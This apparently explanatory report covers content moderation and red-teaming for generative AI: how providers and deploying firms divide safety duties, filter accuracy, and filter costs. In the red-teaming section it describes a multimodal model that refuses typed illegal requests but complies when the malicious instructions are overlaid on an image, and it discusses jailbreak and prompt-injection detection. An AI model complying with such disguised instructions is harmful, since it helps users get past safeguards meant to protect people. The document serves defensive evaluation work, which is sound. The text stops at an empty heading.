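# Content moderation and red-teaming for generative AI: cost, organisation and the division of responsibility

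## What is moderated, what is tested and who is involved

Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the public have to deal with the harmful material these products sometimes produce. Content moderation means catching harmful material while people are using the product, for example by withholding a reply or suspending an account. Red-teaming means trying to make the system produce harmful results, both before and after release, to find and fix its weaknesses.

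A model provider and a deploying firm usually share the work. The provider trains a general-purpose model (a "foundation model") and supplies it to others. The deploying firm builds a product on that model and offers it to users. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT on its own models, while an insurer with a claims assistant is normally only a deploying firm. Sometimes a cloud company supplies the model to the deploying firm. Microsoft, for example, rents OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. It filters and monitors that traffic itself and does not make the prompts or outputs available to OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot see what people do with the model. Microsoft's cloud also offers models that Microsoft has not evaluated, including Anthropic's, and Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety evaluations whichever model they choose.

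What counts as harmful depends first on the provider's usage policy, which sets out what people may do with its models and binds both deploying firms and users. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the policies of 14 consumer tools that generate text or images. They sorted the prohibitions into four groups: content that harms people or public safety, content that violates someone's privacy or copyright, misleading content, and sexual or violent content unsuitable for some audiences. Thirteen of the tools had rules against all four, and all 14 had rules against jailbreaking, which means writing a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Once a user posts an output on a social network, that network's rules apply too. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) covers this separate problem.

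### One exchange from end to end

When a firm's assistant runs on another company's model, safeguards can act on an exchange (one user message and the model's reply) at five points: the model's training, a filter on the input, a filter on the output, account monitoring and user reports.

Before the model reaches users, the provider trains it to decline some requests and to handle others with care. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives self-harm as an example. The company worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on how the model should respond to people in trouble without simply refusing to talk. A firm that deploys the model mostly accepts this training as is, but it can add standing instructions (the system prompt), which the model receives along with the user's message.

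An input filter can check a user's message before the model answers. A filter is an automated classifier that judges an input, an output or a whole exchange for harmful content. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes four main filters, which cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and rate content in each category at one of four severity levels. If a prompt reaches a level that the settings block, the deploying firm's software gets an error instead of an answer, and the firm has to decide what to show the user.

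An output filter checks the model's reply. Many products display an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so the filter may find a problem only when half the answer is already on the screen, and the service then stops mid-answer. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only record is an error message in the response data. This in effect puts availability ahead of filtering, and a deploying firm that prefers the opposite must make its own software check for that message.

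Anthropic can also steer a reply instead of blocking it. When one of its filters detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt.

A second filter can catch much of what the first misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test using 3,112 prompts designed to elicit forbidden images. In the standard mode, an automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. The check on the prompt caught 77% of those, the check on the image caught 87%, and the two together caught 96%. If the two checks failed independently, the combined figure would be about 97%, so the second check helps nearly as much as one could hope. However, the grader is itself a model, and the figures exclude any violating images it missed.

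Account monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges. When Microsoft's algorithms find signs of recurring abuse, the company may sample a customer's prompts and outputs for review, first by an AI model and then, if necessary, by employees. Providers may also monitor the firms that deploy their models. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a firm whose GPT-5 traffic repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. A few abusive users could therefore shut down the firm's whole product. This is one reason OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends attaching a scrambled user identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI trace the abuse to one person.

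User reports come last. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires Play store apps that generate content with AI to let people report offensive output without leaving the app. Practice on the web is less consistent. Gao and colleagues found a general way to report bad output, beyond copyright complaints, in the policies of only five of the 14 tools they studied.

### How this differs from moderating posts

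On a social network, users write the posts and the company decides which ones stay up. Makers of AI tools have borrowed much from that model, including its mix of automated detection and human review, but their own products generate the content. Users have less control over the result than someone writing a post, and may get forbidden material without wanting it. Even so, 12 of the 14 policies that Gao and colleagues read make the user responsible for the output.

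Most of the content is also private. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, explains that this deprives moderators of signals they have on social networks. Social networks learned to find misinformation from the speed and pattern of resharing, often with little attention to what the post said. A conversation between one person and one model has no resharing and no bystanders, so the only person able to report a harmful answer may be the one who asked for it.

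When moderators have only the text to judge, a single exchange may not be enough. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a question that looks ordinary can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a different conversation. OpenAI therefore has a model write short "safety summaries" of worrying context, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only in serious cases. In tests on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updates improved safe responses by 50%. OpenAI does not give the starting level, so it is hard to tell how many failures remain.

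Chatbot users expect a reply within seconds, so a response can't wait in a queue for a moderator the way a post can. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that no person applies the rules at the moment of generation. People are involved earlier, when contract workers help train the filters and see a lot of disturbing material in the process, or later, when reviewers look at what the filters flagged.

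The last difference favours the AI firm, because it can retrain its model and a social network cannot retrain its users. OpenAI's image test shows the effect. The "thinking" mode of the same product, which OpenAI trained to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, broke the rules in 6.7% of attempts, against 22% for the standard mode. The filters caught a smaller share of the thinking mode's violations, 87.5% against 96%, perhaps because these were harder to catch. After filtering, about 99% of outputs were safe in both modes.

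*Speed-Running Content Moderation* uses this kind of advantage to argue that training deserves most of the investment, and that an output filter that has to catch a lot is a sign that something failed earlier. The author now works for an evaluation firm whose business is mostly in the training stage, and OpenAI's figures support only half of the argument. Better training did reduce the number of bad images, but good filters brought the mode that produced more of them down to the same final level. A firm deploying somebody else's model can seldom retrain it, but it can choose a different model, rewrite the model's instructions, narrow what the product will do, or add filters.

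### Searching for failures and measuring them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It measures how often a model fails in known ways, and because every model gets the same prompts, the scores are easy to compare. Red-teaming is a search for failures that nobody has listed yet. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their work at Microsoft in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They insist on keeping red-teaming and benchmarking separate because a benchmark can only capture notions of harm that existed when someone wrote it.

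In one case, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the team laid the malicious instructions over an image. The model would have scored well on a benchmark of typed prompts. In other operations, the team played ordinary users, such as a person grieving or in distress, because a product can also fail people who are not attacking it.

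When a red team finds a prompt that works, that does not establish how likely the prompt is to work again, let alone how often real users will stumble on something similar. Benchmarks do not have this weakness, so the two methods complement each other. After the red team discovers a failure, somebody turns it into a repeatable test, which then shows whether a fix has held. *Reality Check* (2025) likewise treats red-teaming as a complement to conventional evaluation, since it can simulate real use and a static benchmark cannot.

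A provider's tests cannot replace the deploying firm's own. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and the second use carries far more risk. OpenAI advises developers to red-team their own applications with both typical inputs and attempts to break the product.

### Two kinds of cost

Some of these costs grow with traffic, because filters have to process every exchange the firm wants checked and human reviewers have to read some of what the filters flag. If traffic doubles and nothing else changes, both costs roughly double. Even small overheads matter at large scale. Anthropic's filters have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless requests.

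Other costs grow with the number of releases and the level of risk. A firm must write its policies and test its product however many people use it, and must repeat some of this work whenever it changes the model, adds a feature or enters a riskier field such as health. One round of testing is seldom enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack the product, developers repair it and testers attack it again, partly because a repair can introduce a new fault.

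Moderation and testing overlap somewhat, because testing before a release can create running costs after it. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets its model operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. It built new detection methods before launch, which someone then has to run on live traffic.

Moderating traffic with generative AI once looked prohibitively expensive. *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques* (Albergotti, 2022) reported in December 2022 an estimate by Kevin Guo, chief executive of the moderation company Hive, that it would raise costs roughly a hundredfold. Hive then charged about 25 cents per 1,000 items, or $250 per million, which a hundredfold increase would raise to $25,000. Guo was comparing generative AI with the older technology his own company sold, which was also far more accurate in his test.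 His estimate is now out of date, since costs have fallen and OpenAI gives developers a free moderation filter.

### One million exchanges a day

Suppose the imaginary firm's assistant handles one million exchanges a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful exchanges and 999,000 harmless ones a day. Both starting figures are illustrative assumptions, and the 0.1% rate is the less certain of the two.

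There are few real measurements to compare with the assumed rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With some overlap between the groups, the total is a little under 0.1%. However, these are signs of distress, and the reply to a distressed person may be perfectly good. The estimates also leave out fraud, hate speech and everything else in a usage policy. The 0.1% assumption is therefore only the right order of magnitude for a rare problem. The rate of harm could be far higher in a companion app and far lower in a tool for formatting spreadsheets.

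When harmful exchanges are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can flag more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. Suppose a filter has a detection rate (the share of harmful items it flags) of 90% and a false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it wrongly flags) of 1%. Each day it would flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and 9,990 of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, would be 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

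If the firm blocked everything this filter flagged, it would block eleven harmless exchanges for each harmful one, and 100 harmful ones would still get through. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the flags to 1,899 and raise precision to 47%, but the filter would still miss the same 100 harmful exchanges. The alternative is escalation, which means passing a case from an automated check to a more expensive check, to a person, or to someone more senior, and at 10,890 flags a day the cost of that further check matters a great deal.

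## Dividing the safety work between the model provider and the deploying firm

Before paying for filters and further checks, the firm in the example needs to know what its provider already does. This information is usually spread across the commercial terms (the contract), the usage policy, extra terms for particular features, and the technical documentation. Anthropic keeps an index of its terms and emails customers when it changes the main ones.

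Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, if documents conflict, the order form takes precedence, followed by the terms for particular services, the agreement itself and then the usage policy. Any exception a firm negotiates is therefore best written into the order form. OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match its documentation, and otherwise supplies them "as is". This makes the documentation the closest thing to a promise about safeguards, but a weak one, because OpenAI warns developers that its enforcement criteria may change.

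A provider's own app may have safeguards that do not come with its model, so people who know the app can easily overestimate what the model includes. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material, remove the conversation and pause the account for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). These are features of ChatGPT, and a firm that wants them in its own assistant should expect to build them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* notes that the safeguards on its API (the interface through which other firms' software uses its models) also differ from those in Codex, its coding product.

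### Who checks the outputs and warns the users

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final check on outputs to the customer. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer solely responsible for using outputs and for judging whether they are accurate and appropriate. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must also decide which outputs a person should review before anyone relies on them. Neither contract requires the customer to run a filter. The customer could instead rely on human review, or on a product so narrow that little can go wrong, but is responsible for the result either way.

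OpenAI runs its own live checks, but those it documents in detail target a few severe dangers. One set screens for risky activity in biology and chemistry, and another for signs of hacking on models that OpenAI rates as high or critical cybersecurity risks. For more ordinary harms, such as harassment, OpenAI offers a free moderation filter and recommends that developers use it or build their own. Most of the 1,000 harmful exchanges a day in the example would probably involve these ordinary harms. Until the firm adds a filter, it should assume that the model's training is the only protection against them. A firm that rents the same model through Microsoft's cloud is better protected from the start, because Microsoft filters that traffic.

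A firm that does not use the free filter may lose some legal protection. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the company's copyright indemnity (its promise to cover certain claims against the customer) if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant safety feature. A firm that prefers to build its own filter may train it on OpenAI's outputs, despite a general ban on using them to develop competing models, as long as it does not distribute or sell the filter.

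Some duties concern how a model is used rather than whether its text is offensive. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as credit, insurance, housing, employment and medicine. A politely worded loan refusal could break that rule without triggering any content filter. The policies also bar tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

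Products that act on a user's behalf also need a check on the actions themselves. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to compare each proposed action with what they have authorised, and to stop if the reviewing system is unavailable. Microsoft's filters, by contrast, let requests through when the filters fail. OpenAI describes the action review as separate from its own safeguards, so the deploying firm has to supply it.

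Anthropic also requires its customers to warn users that the model's factual statements may be false and need independent checking. OpenAI generally advises firms to explain the model's limitations, but it sets stricter requirements for some features. For example, a firm using its synthetic voice tool must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

### Telling one user from another

OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications. It dropped the requirement in November 2022 and said it would monitor for violations instead. It has since introduced identity checks on organisations, but an analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that these verify the organisation and not its individual users. OpenAI may therefore not know who those users are.

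The optional scrambled user identifiers mentioned earlier partly fill that gap. With them, OpenAI can delay replies to a suspicious user while it runs extra checks, and it can block the identifier if it is highly confident of a violation.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the firm's assistant handles a million exchanges a day and that two users together send five requests a day about dangerous biology. After a week, OpenAI has 35 high-risk requests among seven million exchanges from this one customer. OpenAI can block the two users if the requests carry user identifiers, but otherwise it may cut off the whole assistant.

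Identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or sessions, so the firm has to send the same one separately in each. For images, OpenAI tells developers in its child-safety guide to put the identifier in a field called "user", but treats that field as deprecated on its page about safety checks. A firm should test that the identifiers arrive.

A block also creates work for the firm. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block cannot be reversed. It also expects the firm to stop blocked people from opening new accounts, and warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. Identifiers are therefore of limited use in a product that lets anyone start a new anonymous session. OpenAI recommends requiring users to register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further.

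Anthropic's commercial terms are broader and require the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and how it uses the service. A firm that cannot tell which user sent a prompt would struggle to answer usefully.

### What the provider keeps

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to prevent harm. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, these logs may contain prompts, replies and its classifiers' results. For the firm in the example, OpenAI could therefore hold up to 30 million exchanges at any time.

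OpenAI keeps these logs to help enforce its policies, and may already have deleted a conversation by the time a user complains about it six weeks later. The firm therefore needs its own records and a rule on how long to keep them. The free moderation filter stores no content, so a firm that wants to know later why the filter flagged something has to save the result.

Anthropic treats a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information. It must destroy them promptly on request, except for copies in automatic backups and anything it keeps to comply with the law.

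### When the provider can cut the firm off

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows it to suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if suspension is necessary to deal with a "Security Emergency". That last term is broad, covering use that could reasonably lead to a credible risk of harm, an infringement of someone's rights, or liability for OpenAI. The company promises reasonable efforts to give notice, and it may first ask the firm to suspend the individual user. *OpenAI Business Terms*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, lists much the same three grounds in the version dated January 2026.

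Anthropic's right is at least as wide. It may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any user is breaking its usage policy, so under the terms one user's suspected violation is enough. It may also suspend access if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. It can end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice. A Google policy for its generative AI services, quoted by ConductAtlas, allows the company to suspend access for violations and, in severe or repeated cases, the user's Google account as well.

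A large customer can get better terms. The US government buys OpenAI's services through a reseller, Carahsoft, under a version of the agreement approved in April 2026. It allows OpenAI to suspend the service only if the law requires it or in a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. Breaking the usage policy is no longer sufficient grounds for suspension. This change may protect the customer less than it appears to if "Security Emergency" keeps its usual meaning.

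Most firms will have to accept the standard terms and plan for an interruption in access. OpenAI accepts appeals, and a customer that loses access over suspected hacking can ask support to restore it before the seven-day restriction ends. A second provider's model is a more reliable fallback, but only if the firm has tested it in advance, because it will refuse different requests and come with different checks.

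### Why neither side can do the whole job

The provider seems well placed to do the safety work. It can retrain the model, and it sees traffic from many customers, so it can spot a method of abuse that looks like a handful of odd requests to any one of them. Leaving everything to the provider would be simpler, but it knows little about the products its customers build. OpenAI admits that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. The same request could come from a security team testing its own network or from someone breaking into another company's, and the text may not show which.

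The deploying firm is better placed than the model provider to know how its product is used, because it chose what the product is for and may know whether a user is a verified professional or a 14-year-old. It can also design the product so that many attacks are impossible. OpenAI suggests replacing free-text input with a menu where practical, or answering a customer's question with an existing help article instead of generating a reply. A provider serving thousands of products can't impose either measure on all of them. However, the deploying firm can't fix a weakness in the model, and it can't see when the same attack is used against other firms.

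The firm also has limited means of checking the provider's share of the safety work. OpenAI wants developers to red-team their applications, but its usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. The sensible reading is that a firm may attack its own product but needs permission to attack the underlying model. However, the same prompt can attack both, and a batch of such prompts could trigger the account checks. A firm planning serious tests should get OpenAI's written agreement first.

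### Arrangements that move the line

With OpenAI's approval, a customer can use zero data retention, which keeps prompts and replies out of the abuse logs. The customer then becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. This changes the contract little, because the ordinary agreement already makes the customer responsible for its users' activity. The larger change is that OpenAI can no longer look for patterns in past conversations, so the customer has to do that itself.

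To store data in a region outside the United States, a firm needs OpenAI's approval for special controls on the abuse logs. A decision about where to store data can therefore change who is able to investigate abuse, even if the firm didn't consider safety when making it. The people responsible for moderation should hear about the decision before it takes effect.

Zero retention has exceptions, too. OpenAI scans images and files that customers submit for child sexual abuse material, and keeps suspect images for manual review whatever the settings. For suspected hacking, it blocks individual requests as well, sometimes mid-reply. It can also withdraw zero retention for a particular model if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must tell the customer in writing beforehand, and its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. An intermediate option, Private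 Safety Processing, allows automated monitoring under zero retention but requires the customer to set up storage that the customer controls.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on the firm's own examples, gives the firm some of the control it otherwise lacks. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but the firm should still repeat its own tests, because those checks cannot establish that the new model suits its product and the extra training may have weakened some of the original refusals. Fine-tuning jobs are ineligible for zero retention.

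Open-weight models shift the most safety work to the deploying firm. If the firm downloads a model whose trained parameters are public and runs it on its own servers, the provider sees none of the traffic, so it cannot filter replies, notice repeat offenders or cut anyone off. The firm gets only the safeguards trained into the model, and further training can undo some of those. In exchange, the firm can retrain the model as it likes, if it has the skill.

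Developers of open models can still supply safety tools. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released written safety policies that developers can give to gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight model for classifying content. The policies cover subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reported that they can also work with other models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) noted that they do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal safeguards. The policies give a firm a useful draft, but a firm that adopts them unchanged still has to decide what its own teenage users need.

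A firm that gets a model through an intermediary has another set of arrangements to check, and the provider's rules usually still apply. Anthropic's usage policy binds customers who buy through Carahsoft, as well as those customers' users. In 2024, firms using Anthropic's models through Google's cloud still accepted terms with Anthropic itself (Anthropic, 2024). Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for ordinary apps that contain a model.

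User identifiers can get lost between the deploying firm and the model provider. Vercel, which runs a gateway to models from several providers, can pass them on to OpenAI, but Vercel's *Safety identifiers* shows that where the identifier goes depends on the request format. The firm should also ask whose account its traffic runs under, because that determines who receives a warning and who loses access.

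### Child safety as a worked case

OpenAI's recent advice on child sexual abuse material shows how this division works for one severe harm. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a new detection tool and resources for developers in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Its guide for app builders, *Build with child safety in mind*, starts from the position that developers are responsible for their users' compliance with the law. The guide also covers products not meant for children, particularly those with messaging, uploads, image editing or payments.

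The first steps take little work. The firm should prohibit child sexual exploitation in its rules, give users a visible way to report it, and link every upload to a user. Detection takes more work. To find known images, the firm needs software that computes a digital fingerprint of each picture and a list of fingerprints of known abuse material. Some suppliers offer only one of the two. To find new images, the firm needs a classifier. OpenAI now offers one free to vetted organisations, and estimates that it finds about as much abuse as the company's existing tool while flagging 48% fewer images.

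The free moderation filter's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so a firm that relied on the filter for an image-editing app would have no specific check for such material in images.

OpenAI can scan only the images that reach it. If the assistant also lets users store pictures or send them to each other, those files may never reach OpenAI, and nobody will check them unless the firm does. A misunderstanding is especially likely here because a firm might reasonably think that OpenAI's scan covers these files too.

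OpenAI also asks developers to decide in advance who reviews reports, who handles urgent cases and who may act against a user. For riskier products, it says developers should also carry out a risk assessment before launch and whenever a high-risk feature changes. OpenAI calls this guidance a starting point and says it is neither legal advice nor a universal standard of care, so completing the checklist doesn't show that a firm has met its legal duties.

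### Who does what in the example

The table is for a firm that buys directly from a provider with terms like OpenAI's, keeps the default data retention and has not fine-tuned the model. The figures are illustrative.

| Task | Who does it | Who can check it | If both assume the other does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Provider | The firm, by testing its own product within the provider's rules | The firm launches with refusals that do not suit its users |
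| Filter ordinary harmful content, such as harassment | Firm, perhaps with the provider's free filter | The firm, by sampling exchanges | Nothing flags the 1,000 harmful exchanges a day |
| Watch for severe misuse, such as weapons or hacking | Provider across all customers, firm within its product | Each sees only part of the other's work | A persistent abuser continues until the provider acts against the firm |
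| Attach an identifier to each user's requests | Firm | Provider, which can see whether identifiers arrive | Two abusers can cost every user the service |
| Read the provider's warnings and act on them | Firm | Provider, if the misuse continues | The warning sits in an unread inbox and access ends about a week later |
| Keep blocked users from returning | Firm | Provider, if it recognises the same behaviour | The same person returns under a new identifier |
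| Tell users that answers may be wrong | Firm | Anyone who opens the product | Users act on false answers, and the firm may be in breach of contract |
| Put a person in charge of high-stakes decisions | Firm | Provider, by asking how the firm uses the model | The software refuses a loan and nobody has looked at the case |
| Scan images for child sexual abuse material | Provider for images sent to the model, firm for everything else | Each can check only the files it receives | Pictures that users store or share go unscanned |
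| Keep records for complaints and investigations | Provider for up to 30 days, firm for as long as it needs | The firm, by trying to reconstruct an old case | Nobody can establish what the assistant told the user |
| Retest after a change to the model or its instructions | Provider for the model, firm for the product | The firm, by comparing results before and after | Users are the first to find the new fault |

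## Choosing and running automated filters

In the running example, the deploying firm has most of the responsibility for catching ordinary harmful content. Before choosing a filter, it has to write down what it wants to catch, because a filter can only enforce what somebody has defined.

### Turning a policy into a filter

The provider's usage policy is a start, but it is usually too general to serve as instructions for a filter. A ban on harassment, for example, does not settle whether an assistant may help someone write an angry letter to a landlord. The firm's own policy should list the kinds of harm it cares about, describe what it allows and forbids under each, and give borderline examples. It should also specify how to respond to each kind, since the firm may want to block a request for a scam script but answer a message about self-harm.

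*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers, which required a common list of harm categories. Some existing lists had more than 50 categories, and others gave cyberattacks several entries while grouping assault, drug offences and harassment together. The study used 11 categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harm to minors, manipulation (including scams and misinformation), hate speech, physical harm, privacy, self-harm, sexual content, other illegal activities, and a group for cheating, fake credentials and spam. A firm can start from a list like this, drop what cannot arise in its product and add what is missing. An insurer, for example, might add advice on inflating a claim.

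The firm then has to compare its list with the filter's. In the BELLS-O tests, Microsoft's text filter caught 93% of the prompts about sexual content and 90% of those about hate speech and self-harm, but only 13% of those about privacy and 7% of those about cyberattacks. The figures come from a single run, but they are consistent with a filter built around hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It may work well for a narrower policy despite its overall detection rate of 53%.

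Several suppliers let customers add their own rules. Microsoft's customers can create a category, upload examples and train the service to detect similar content, according to its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers combine general content filters with banned words, forbidden topics and checks for sensitive information, and use different combinations for different products. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the written policy each time it classifies content. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules and generates training examples from it. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

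A longer policy does not always make a filter more accurate. Waibl and colleagues gave four general-purpose models three different instructions: a bare yes-or-no question, a longer version that referred to usage policies, and that longer version with all 11 categories added. Two of the models were most accurate with the bare question. Mistral Large 3 did best with the second instruction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored ten points higher with either of the longer instructions than with the bare question. The test prompts were all clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so a model could judge most of them without reading any rules. It could not infer a firm's own rule about inflated claims, so the firm has to supply that rule and test its wording.

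### How BELLS-O compared the filters

BELLS-O is especially useful to a firm choosing a filter because it measures price and delay as well as accuracy, and because none of its authors sells filters. An earlier comparison of 24 systems came from a vendor whose own products led most categories.

The tests of ordinary moderation use 1,400 prompts, of which 300 are harmless, and 1,300 prompt-reply pairs. The researchers wrote some of the prompts themselves, took others from existing datasets and generated the rest with an uncensored model. A small Mistral model won the first run by a wide margin, scoring about 97%, apparently because another Mistral model had written part of the test and left traces of its style. After the researchers reworded the generated prompts, its score fell to 94% and no other system's score changed much. A firm that uses a model to write its test prompts should therefore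 be wary of good results from a filter from the same model family.

The 33 systems fall into two groups. Specialised filters are models trained to detect unsafe content, and most of them are small. The rest are general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.2, instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. The best systems in each group perform about equally well on ordinary moderation. Qwen3Guard-8B, a specialised filter that anyone can download, detected 94.9% of the harmful prompts, and the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The top five systems on replies scored between 94.3% and 96.1%, and three of them were general-purpose models.

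The specialised filters were about five times as fast as the general-purpose models. Qwen3Guard-8B took 0.19 seconds to judge a prompt and 0.13 seconds to judge a reply, while GPT-5.2 took more than a second for either. Part of the gap arose because many of the specialised filters ran on a rented machine, while the general-purpose models were called over the internet. Among the systems called over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast.

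Accuracy also depended heavily on the category. On average, the systems detected over 90% of harmful prompts in each of the categories for weapons of mass destruction and harm to minors, but only 74% for manipulation and 66% for cheating and spam. OpenAI's free moderation filter caught 74% of harmful prompts overall but only 38% of those in the manipulation category. Most firms face more risk from users writing scam emails than from users building weapons, so a filter's overall score may overstate how well it would work for them.

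Some models did much better on replies than on prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 38% of the self-harm prompts but 89% of the harmful self-harm replies, possibly because a message about self-harm may deserve an answer, whereas a reply that encourages it is plainly harmful. If the firm can afford only one check in such a category, checking outputs seems the better choice.

### Jailbreaks

General-purpose models did better on jailbreaks than specialised detectors. The BELLS-O jailbreak tests contain about 19,000 prompts, including harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Specialised detectors wrongly flagged a median of 50% of those harmless requests, compared with 14% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 82% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.2 caught about 90% and flagged 16%.

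False alarms would be much rarer on ordinary traffic, because few people phrase a harmless question like a jailbreak. Some firms would be happy to block those who do. But Lakera Guard also flagged 20% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary moderation test, so odd wording does not explain all its false alarms.

Specialised detectors again did best on prompt injection, where material the model reads contains instructions meant to take control of it. PIGuard, a small detector, caught 92% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69%. The researchers asked those models whether the text was harmful, not whether it contained an injection, so a better question might close some of the gap.

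The main benefit of paying for a newer or larger model was fewer false alarms when detecting jailbreaks. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.2 but also caught fewer attacks. A firm therefore can't choose a filter just by buying the most capable model it can afford.

### What the filters would cost the firm

The table applies the BELLS-O measurements to the running example, with one check on each input and one on each output. The annual costs are illustrative and cover computing only.

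| Filter | Detection rate, inputs / outputs | False-positive rate, inputs / outputs | Seconds per check, inputs / outputs | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's free moderation filter | 74.1% / 69.9% | 2.3% / 0.7% | 0.34 / 0.32 | $0 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% / 96.1% | 1.7% / 6.9% | 0.43 / 0.44 | $16,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% / 94.6% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.72 / 0.76 | $62,000 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.9% / 95.8% | 0% / 0% | 0.19 / 0.13 | $78,000, or $5,500 in large batches |
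| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% / 95.4% | 0.3% / 0% | 1.04 / 1.12 | $527,000 |

Qwen3Guard-8B costs $0.129 per 1,000 prompts and $0.086 per 1,000 replies, so screening a million of each per day costs $215 a day, or about $78,000 a year. GPT-5.2 costs $0.95 per 1,000 replies, so screening only the replies at that volume would cost about $347,000 a year.

The $78,000 is the cost if the firm's machines handle one text at a time. The chips that run these models work far more efficiently on many texts at once, so in batches of 512 the same filter would cost about $15 a day, or $5,500 a year. A live assistant is unlikely to get that price, because at one million exchanges a day, or about 12 a second, 512 messages would take some 44 seconds to arrive, which is longer than users will wait.

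The firm can use smaller batches, but it also has to keep a chip running when traffic is low. In large batches, one chip of the kind the researchers used could do the whole day's work in about ten hours. At their assumed price of $1.50 an hour, running one chip around the clock costs about $13,000 a year, and running two costs about $26,000. That range is probably more realistic, but it excludes the wages of the people who look after the chips.

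General-purpose models are getting cheaper to use. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* listed GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.22 per million input tokens, an eighth of the $1.75 that GPT-5.2 cost in the BELLS-O tests. If the newer model used the same number of tokens, the $347,000 bill would drop to roughly $40,000. BELLS-O did not test the newer model, so a firm would have to measure its accuracy before using it.

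All these estimates are probably too low for a real assistant, because the BELLS-O texts are mostly short, direct requests. The filter has to process much more text when a user pastes in a contract or is twenty messages into a conversation. If the firm's texts were five times as long, running GPT-5.2 on outputs would cost about $1.7 million a year. Accuracy could also be worse than in the moderation tests, which are almost entirely in English and contain no long conversations or real traffic.

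### Renting a filter

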